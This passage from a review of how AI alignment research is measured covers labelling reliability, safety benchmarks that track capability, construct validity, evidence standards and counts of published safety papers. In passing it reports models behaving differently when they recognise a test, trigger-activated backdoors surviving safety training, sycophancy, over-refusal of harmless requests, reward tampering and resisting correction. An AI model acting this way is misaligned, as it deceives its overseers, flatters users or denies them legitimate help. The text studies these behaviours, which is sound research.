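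*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is closer to this report's subject. It used GPT-5.4-mini to classify research ideas by the opportunity they pursue and the method they propose. Average kappas between the model and two of the authors ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, but the authors seem to have checked the model's labels instead of labeling the ideas independently. Haman cites an experiment in which a language model's suggestions changed people's labels on subjective tasks, and warns that this can inflate the model's measured performance.

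Labelling errors are especially misleading when researchers compare groups. Suppose forum posts and conference papers appeal to rigour equally often, but a model detects it more easily in an experiment than in a philosophical argument. Researchers will then find a difference that doesn't exist. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 social science coding tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, they reached the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. They found no correlation between this risk and how well human coders agreed on the task.

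Newer models should do better, since Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions, though even highly accurate ones still led to some. The study also found that researchers could cheat by picking a convenient model and rewording the prompt a few times, which let them find a "statistically significant" effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A team studying research values should choose its model and prompt before seeing the results, and publish any alternatives it tried.

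It would be unwise to rely on models alone, but a combination of human and machine coding looks practical.

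## Do the benchmarks and standards of evidence support the safety claims?

Coding shows what authors appeal to, but even perfect coding can't show whether the appeal is justified. If a paper says that a method raised a model's "truthfulness" score by ten points, every coder may label the sentence as benchmark performance, even though the benchmark mostly measures how much the model knows. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether safety benchmarks have this problem. The term means presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety.

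### Which safety scores rise with general ability?

The test needs a single number for each model's general capability. Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that one with widely scattered scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, its capability score is:

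*c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, while the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The last step is to rank the models by capability, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

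| What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions used in scalable oversight experiments | QuALITY 0.89; GPQA 0.78 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66; AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
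| Avoiding social bias | BBQ (clear questions) 0.77; Winogender 0.76; Discrim-Eval 0.33; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | GCG −0.28; human-written prompts −0.31; TAP −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help build weapons or hack computers | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

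Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability. In their results, more capable models know more about what people consider right and wrong, but they don't behave better in game-based tests, and they flatter users more.

WMDP scores correlate with capability about as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but negatively, because WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. A strong negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is independent of capability. WMDP's advantage is that a developer can't improve the score just by training a larger model.

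The formula for a score can matter as much as the subject of the test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 50 per cent confident and right 50 per cent of the time, while another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.09, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

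### A property can follow capability and still matter

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve, because if a property improves as models become more capable, developers will probably deliver it anyway. This is the main argument for "safety gains separable from capability gains", one of the research values in the draft codebook.

But a rank correlation shows only that more capable models do better, not that any of them does well enough. If the share of false medical answers fell steadily from 20 per cent in the weakest model to 5 per cent in the strongest, the correlation would be perfect, but the best model would still get one answer in twenty wrong. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, says that properties like this can be left to capabilities researchers. That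 seems reasonable only if the errors become rare before people start relying on the answers.

A commenter on the summary, shash42, argued that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have put more safety work into them. A safety score could then rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models researchers choose, and suggested that the method works best on models trained with similar techniques.

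With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are also imprecise. By a rough calculation that treats the models as independent, the correlation of 0.33 for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the 0.79 for MT-Bench with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. The evidence that some benchmarks track capability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular benchmark does not.

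None of this undermines a paper that trains the same model with and without a new method and finds that the method makes it more truthful. The model's size doesn't change, so it can't explain the difference. The method might still have made the model more capable, but researchers can check for that. The correlations are a much bigger problem for a company that cites a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that its new, larger model is safer. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers can rely on norms to keep these two uses of a benchmark separate. They note that BBQ included its clear questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result.

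### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It analysed 48, leaving out those that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to answer format. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same topic. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to the older models that Ren and colleagues tested.

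Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, have their own benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of them, using up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores when the researchers averaged a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used its accuracy on safe records alone. As with calibration, whether a test appears to measure capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score.

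A worse problem is that R-Judge's main score can rank a program that calls every record unsafe above models that can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. The score is the F1 for spotting unsafe records, which make up 52.7 per cent of the total. Answering "unsafe" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so the F1 is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. A paper that reported only this score could therefore credit a model with good judgement when it had simply labelled every record unsafe.

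### Does the test measure what its name says?

Psychologists call this question construct validity. They developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies just as well to "harmlessness" or "reasoning" in a language model. A test has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the property it names.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with the problem. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 for the review.

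The experts found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

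These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general. Only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks, or about 36 papers, concerned alignment, though Bean and colleagues say that alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts such as harmlessness. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance. The percentages are therefore approximate, but a few misjudged papers could hardly turn 16 per cent into a majority.

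One way to check a benchmark's validity is to see whether it agrees with other tests of the same property. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often fail this check. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. A paper's report of reduced "bias" on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of reduced bias on another.

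Researchers can also check whether results on a test track tests of something else more closely than tests of what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, given only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

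The scoring method can also make benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that pairs tended to rank models similarly when both used a language model as the judge. After they accounted for this, being meant to measure the same concept no longer predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. In the 134 models with complete scores, it found three underlying traits, which it calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 47 per cent for a single "safety" trait. But some of the difference between the traits could come from the scoring. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use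 language models as judges, while both in the contextual harm group look for particular strings of text. One of those two, AdvBench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so we might have expected to find it in the refusal group.

Scores on two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a benchmark that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, even though language models judged all three. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones. If a paper reports only a higher refusal rate, its method may have made the model less useful without improving its judgement.

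Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't always mean one is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Safety" may be a similar mixture, in which case benchmark creators should say which part they are testing.

### What counts as rigour?

A convincing argument needs more than a valid test. Researchers who praise rigour may mean proofs, controlled experiments, successful replications, searches for the worst case or clear definitions, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

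A proof guarantees that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions are true of a real system. One standard attack on image classifiers changes each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. A proof that no such change can fool a classifier would be more convincing than a test in which the attack failed, but it wouldn't cover a photograph taken from an unusual angle.

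A controlled experiment can show that a method caused an improvement, provided that nothing else differed between the models, but the improvement may not be in the intended property. If a bias score mostly reflects reasoning, a better score may be convincing evidence of better reasoning rather than less bias. Experiments therefore need clear concepts to be rigorous, as philosophy does.

Safety claims are also hard to support with averages. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* random tests without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 passed tests, the rate could still be 0.03 per cent, which is 3,000 failures a day for a system that answers 10 million questions a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and nobody is trying to make the system fail.

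Most safety benchmarks make rare or severe failures hard to see. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only known risks that their creators had specified in advance, while 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms.

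Yu and colleagues use results from Claude 3 Haiku to show how misleading a pass rate can be. The model refused 97.8 per cent of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm came up in 0.05 per cent of requests and sexual content in 5.93 per cent. Multiplying each share by the proportion the model didn't refuse suggests that about 0.001 per cent of all requests would get an unsafe answer about self-harm, and 0.9 per cent one about sexual content. (The published table gives 0.12 per cent for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The estimated exposure therefore differs by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 points. Frequency is not enough either, because one answer that encourages someone to harm themselves could matter more than hundreds of explicit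 stories.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Dung applies the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that, because evidence never completely rules out error, scientists have to consider which errors would do more harm. Wrongly declaring an AI system safe will often be worse than wrongly declaring it unsafe. A small experiment may be enough to suggest what to study next but not to justify releasing a system to millions of people.

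### A pilot study of ten alignment papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research needs stricter standards than the rest of machine learning. Most machine learning papers show that a system can do something, usually by reporting its average performance, whereas a safety claim is that a system won't do something, even in the worst case. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices to see how often they meet such standards.

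| Practice | Share of papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Stating limitations or remaining risks | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting of results | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie was the only coder and had a stake in finding that independent verification was missing, because it is one of the eight norms the paper proposes. The intervals account for chance in the choice of papers but not for mistakes or bias in the coding. Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

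The 40 per cent figure reflects Navaie's choice of papers more than it reflects the field. All four papers that reported worst-case results were about red-teaming or robustness, where the aim is to find failures. None of the four papers on RLHF or the two on interpretability reported such results. If Navaie had picked eight papers on red-teaming, the figure might have been 80 per cent. The difference between topics is more informative, though it rests on very few papers.

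The zero for independent verification is partly a result of the method. Navaie looked for papers that cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of their own central claim. Authors can hardly cite a replication of a result they are just announcing. To find out whether other teams confirmed it, Navaie would have had to search later papers. Still, authors can arrange an outside audit before publication, and none of these ten papers reported one.

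Navaie acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is only somewhat encouraging, because any substantial discussion of limitations was enough to count. In a separate audit of eight well-known alignment papers, none kept a structured record of its assumptions, unknowns and possible failures. Three of the four groups of papers averaged between 0.75 and 1 for independent verification on a scale from 0 to 2, although Navaie says every group scored "near zero". A second person checked only three of the eight papers, with agreement measured at a kappa of 0.79, so the audit is better evidence that people can apply the scoring rules than that the field fails to meet them.

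The proposed code sets different standards for different kinds of research. For early conceptual work, it mainly calls for authors to label conjectures clearly and keep track of uncertainties. For a claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, it requires independent replication or a serious attempt to break the result. This seems sensible, since requiring an outside audit of every new idea would make new ideas very hard to explore.

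### From one model to the next

Even a rigorous result may hold only for the models in the experiment. In their work on agents, Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found an apparent trade-off: models that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge were more willing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If they had published after testing seven models, other researchers might have tried to explain a trade-off that didn't exist.

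Testing more models makes a result more convincing for models of that generation, but it can't show what will happen with later ones, because the relationship between benchmark scores and capability may change as models improve. adamk and colleagues report that TruthfulQA scores correlated less closely with capability among weaker models than among later ones. They expect a similar change with sycophancy, which had been getting worse as models became more capable but would then start to improve.

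Artificial test settings are another reason for caution about safety claims. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour use a sandbox, a closed environment where actions have no real consequences. A sandbox lets researchers test dangerous behaviour safely, but a model that recognizes the test may behave differently outside it. To study whether this can be detected, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models were extra cautious on only some questions, a statistical check for odd patterns of answers caught at least 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of normal models. This is promising, but a model that decided for itself to hide its behaviour might do so more carefully than one following a simple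 instruction.

An artificial experiment can establish a modest claim. Dung describes a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Standard alignment techniques sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. One such failure is enough to refute the claim that these techniques always work, however artificial the trigger. But because the researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose, the study doesn't show how likely it is to arise in ordinary training.

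A success is harder to generalize. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues used less capable models, such as GPT-2, to supervise the training of more capable ones, such as GPT-4. Under some conditions, the more capable models outperformed their supervisors. This supports the hope that people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, but how strongly depends on whether people's mistakes resemble GPT-2's and whether a superhuman system would learn from human supervision the way GPT-4 learned from GPT-2's. Repeating the experiment with newer pairs of models would show whether the effect lasts as both become more capable, but the supervisors would still be models rather than people.

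## Which alignment problems get published, and by whom?

To find out which problems researchers left alone, someone has to count papers by topic, because checking the evidence in published papers can't reveal them. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. That label is somewhat broader than alignment because it also covers subjects such as policy and deliberate misuse.

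Safety papers grew from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 papers, not counting that year's NeurIPS). Their share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent.

The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Silva and Oduro did much the same for ten conferences, including these three, so we can compare the results.

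| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
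| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Alignment training includes RLHF and other ways of training a model to behave as intended. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Control researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is working against its developers. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

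In both counts, interpretability and alignment training make up about half of all safety papers, while control and model organisms barely appear. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams used DeepSeek models, similar lists of topics and many of the same papers.

Adversarial robustness is twice as common in the first count as in the second, and red-teaming is less common, but together the two topics make up 25 per cent of the papers in both. The teams apparently found about the same amount of research on attacks and defences but divided it differently, so we can't conclude much from which topic comes third.

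Assigning each paper only one main topic probably makes some problems look more neglected than they are. Some topics, such as interpretability and red-teaming, are methods that researchers can use to study others, such as deception and biological weapons. If a team searches a model's internal computations for signs of deception, its paper may be counted only under interpretability.

The number of safety papers is uncertain. Silva and Oduro's software first flagged 3,172 papers, then kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal. Keeping them all would have raised safety's share at the ten conferences from 3.1 to 4.6 per cent. When a model from another company repeated the second step on a sample, the two models' labels matched in 85 per cent of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The growth in safety's share is better established, since it is much the same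 with or without the second step.

### A broader definition gives a different field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that people associate AI safety too closely with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or its future. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risks each paper addresses.

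The most common of their eight risk types was noise and outliers, which includes mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. Silva and Oduro reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems, so they would have counted much of the research on noise as reliability rather than safety.

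This supports Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's point that many people work on making AI safe without having existential risk in mind. It is weaker evidence of how common each kind of work is, because searching for "robust" favors papers on robustness. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth, and left out research forums.

The broader definition also brings in a wider range of methods. The largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, and the next largest trained agents in simulations. About 10 per cent presented theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. Others reviewed the literature or made philosophical arguments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that the tested algorithms often lacked the guarantees a proof provides.

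### What conference counts leave out

A topic can be rare at conferences because few people work on it, because they publish elsewhere, or because reviewers reject their papers. Neither conference count includes rejected submissions. If reviewers accepted a quarter of the papers on agent foundations, the 27 in the first count would represent about 108 submissions, which would suggest that few researchers are interested in the topic. If reviewers accepted one in twenty, there would have been 540 submissions, which would suggest that reviewers lack interest in it.

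Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, so its near-absence from conferences is unsurprising. But the conference counts also leave out some very empirical work. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops and some conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The three-conference count probably did too, because its totals for 2022 and 2023 match theirs exactly. Both counts therefore miss many papers whose main contribution is a benchmark, even though the field seems to prize them.

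Collecting papers through citations leaves different gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out and read those on safety. The database includes preprints that never reached a conference but, like other collections built this way, is biased towards its starting papers. It also misses most blog posts and, as its creator found when a reader asked, everything from Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpretability. This method can therefore undercount interpretability, even though it is the most common topic in the conference counts.

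### What AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to a single category.

| Research approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
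| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 |

The company papers concentrated on much the same topics as the later conference papers, with human feedback and interpretability the most common. But the count of zero papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with each other, is misleading. DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues explain that their rules excluded such papers, for example because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

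Companies also keep some safety research to themselves. Publishing a defence against jailbreaks might help attackers get around it, and a method that makes a model both safer and more capable could be useful to competitors. Delaney and colleagues therefore asked what companies would gain from each approach, considering their reputation, regulation and the usefulness of their products. Better human feedback does well on all three counts because it makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to offend people or give illegal advice. Model organisms do badly, since publicizing a deliberately deceptive model could alarm the public or encourage regulation, and evidence that a company knew about a danger could count against it in court.

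Delaney and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern but didn't test it against what happened inside the companies. They deliberately left out the values of staff and managers, though all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They suggest that Anthropic's large output on interpretability may reflect its history and values more than commercial incentives.

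*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, in eight categories. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before a product's release. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' work.

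Strauss and colleagues argue that companies and universities both neglect what happens after release. Of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, only 4 per cent from companies and 6 per cent from universities dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The researchers found these papers by keyword, so they will have missed some that used other terms and included some that weren't about risk. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers, for instance, were safety or reliability research.

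The gap between companies and universities is small, and its direction varies by topic. Companies published less on medicine and misinformation, but papers on hallucinations and other factual or coding errors made up about 1.6 per cent of their output, twice the universities' share. This fits Delaney and colleagues' analysis, since customers are likely to notice when a chatbot invents facts.

The categories also account for some of the apparent focus on work before release. The alignment category is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", and each paper could belong to only one category. Several papers on sycophancy were placed there, although a chatbot that flatters its users harms them after release. Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine the testing papers and found that only about 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems in use. The share was similar for companies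 and universities.

Strauss and colleagues blame the small number of papers on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. They also point to a lack of data, which has nothing to do with researchers' values. Companies can see how millions of people use their products, while outsiders mostly have to rely on reported incidents and small or outdated collections of chats. A university researcher may want to study how chatbots affect lonely people but have no suitable data. The small number of papers could therefore reflect both reluctance at companies and lack of access at universities.

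### Most of the growth comes from outside the established groups

The team that ran the three-conference count also searched the full text of safety papers for links to any of a list of safety organizations and funders. It found links in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers it could retrieve. The share of papers with links fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or about 16 per cent, in 2026. The team estimates that it missed around a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall.

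MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most papers with 48, slightly ahead of the research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other organization, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Company researchers evidently join many projects that other organizations lead.

The topics at recent conferences are a poor guide to what dedicated safety organizations want, because they mostly reflect the choices of machine learning researchers outside those organizations. These researchers may have brought their existing skills and standards to alignment work.

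### The split between safety and ethics

Research on AI ethics also concerns whether AI systems behave as people want, but it focuses on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined how often people in the two fields work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the other 609 as mixed.

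They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same camp. If two camps of equal size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent, so the split looks substantial.

But the split between safety and ethics may be less clean than it sounds, because 51 per cent of authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if there are exactly two camps, so the calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the camps depend on a few people to connect them, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When they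 shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the split.

The relative size of the safety and ethics camps is uncertain too. Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety at an overlapping set of conferences. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety, which explains part of the difference. Their keywords also matched only 80 per cent of a set of known ethics papers, compared with 91 per cent of known safety papers.

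### What a corpus from one side misses

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers often used participatory methods, which involve affected people in the research, but safety researchers almost never did. Only the safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

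Ethics and safety researchers can use the same methods to serve different values. Both try to explain how AI systems reach their decisions. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Coders who read only safety papers might define a good explanation as one that accurately describes a model's internal computations. If they also read ethics papers, they would also need to ask whether a person who was refused a loan could understand the explanation and use it to appeal.

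Combining Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers would raise the share that studied people from about 1 per cent to about 7 per cent, and lower the share that analysed models' internal workings from about 38 per cent to about 14 per cent. Both sets of figures are correct, but the safety papers support the conclusion that "alignment researchers rarely study people" much more strongly than the combined corpus does.

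Some of the missing papers clearly concern alignment. Silva and Oduro describe studies which found that alignment training and filters meant to remove toxic language could harm speakers of African American English. These studies show safety methods not working as intended, but they were presented as ethics research. A count of alignment papers that excluded everything labelled "ethics" would leave them out, and would therefore omit their work on who is harmed by a method's mistakes.

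The AI safety and AI ethics fields may be growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety abstracts has become more like that of ethics abstracts, but they caution that this could be partly because researchers now use the same AI tools to write abstracts.

### What a large share can mean

Counts by topic can show where published work is accumulating, but not why researchers chose those topics. Interpretability, for example, may lead the conference counts because researchers think it is the most promising way to make AI safe. But Delaney and colleagues point out that it also suits universities, because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. A doctoral student with a small budget and a deadline might choose it for those reasons alone.

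The creator of the database of nearly 4,000 papers is more critical, arguing that most of them contribute little to preventing a catastrophe because researchers are pursuing novelty, citations and jobs. Language models are so complex that there is always another interesting paper to write about them. This could explain why there are so many papers, but the post doesn't include a test of the explanation, and researchers who want jobs can also care about safety.

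Funding is another possible explanation. In the three-conference count, 120 safety papers credited the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder appeared in more than ten. But 120 is only about 5 per cent of the papers, so direct grants from charities can't account for most of the output. Funders could still have a larger indirect influence, for instance by paying to train people who later publish without mentioning them.

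Labels may also exaggerate both interpretability's lead and the field's growth. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason can count as safety even if it uses toy models, so work done only out of curiosity about neural networks could add to the total. And if authors have learned that reviewers like to read about safety, they may describe an experiment as safety research in 2026 that they would have called robustness research in 2019. A model that classifies papers from titles and abstracts alone could easily record this as a change in what people study. Researchers could check by removing the sentences about motivation from a sample of old and new abstracts, then asking coders to classify what remains.

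## Do citations favour problems that are easy to test?

People who complain that alignment researchers chase citations assume that work on some problems is cited more than work on others. They usually suspect that the advantage goes to tractable problems, on which researchers can soon make measurable progress with existing tools. The hypothesis is that alignment papers on tractable empirical problems gain more citations than conceptual alignment papers of the same age, when neither group has an advantage from its topics, authors or places of publication.

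To make the hypothesis falsifiable, researchers should set a minimum citation advantage in advance, such as 20 per cent more citations after three years. If the data ruled out an advantage that large, the hypothesis would be wrong, or at least too weak to matter much.

The hypothesis also assumes that empirical papers address tractable problems, which isn't always true. A short proof in agent foundations is conceptual, but anyone with the right training might check it in an afternoon. A study of how ten years of talking to chatbots affects people would be empirical but extremely hard to do. A good test would record separately whether a paper is empirical and whether its problem is tractable.

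No published study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between other groups of papers.

### Benchmarks and other safety papers

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) compared 31 safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three topics: jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read). All the papers came out between November 2022 and November 2024.

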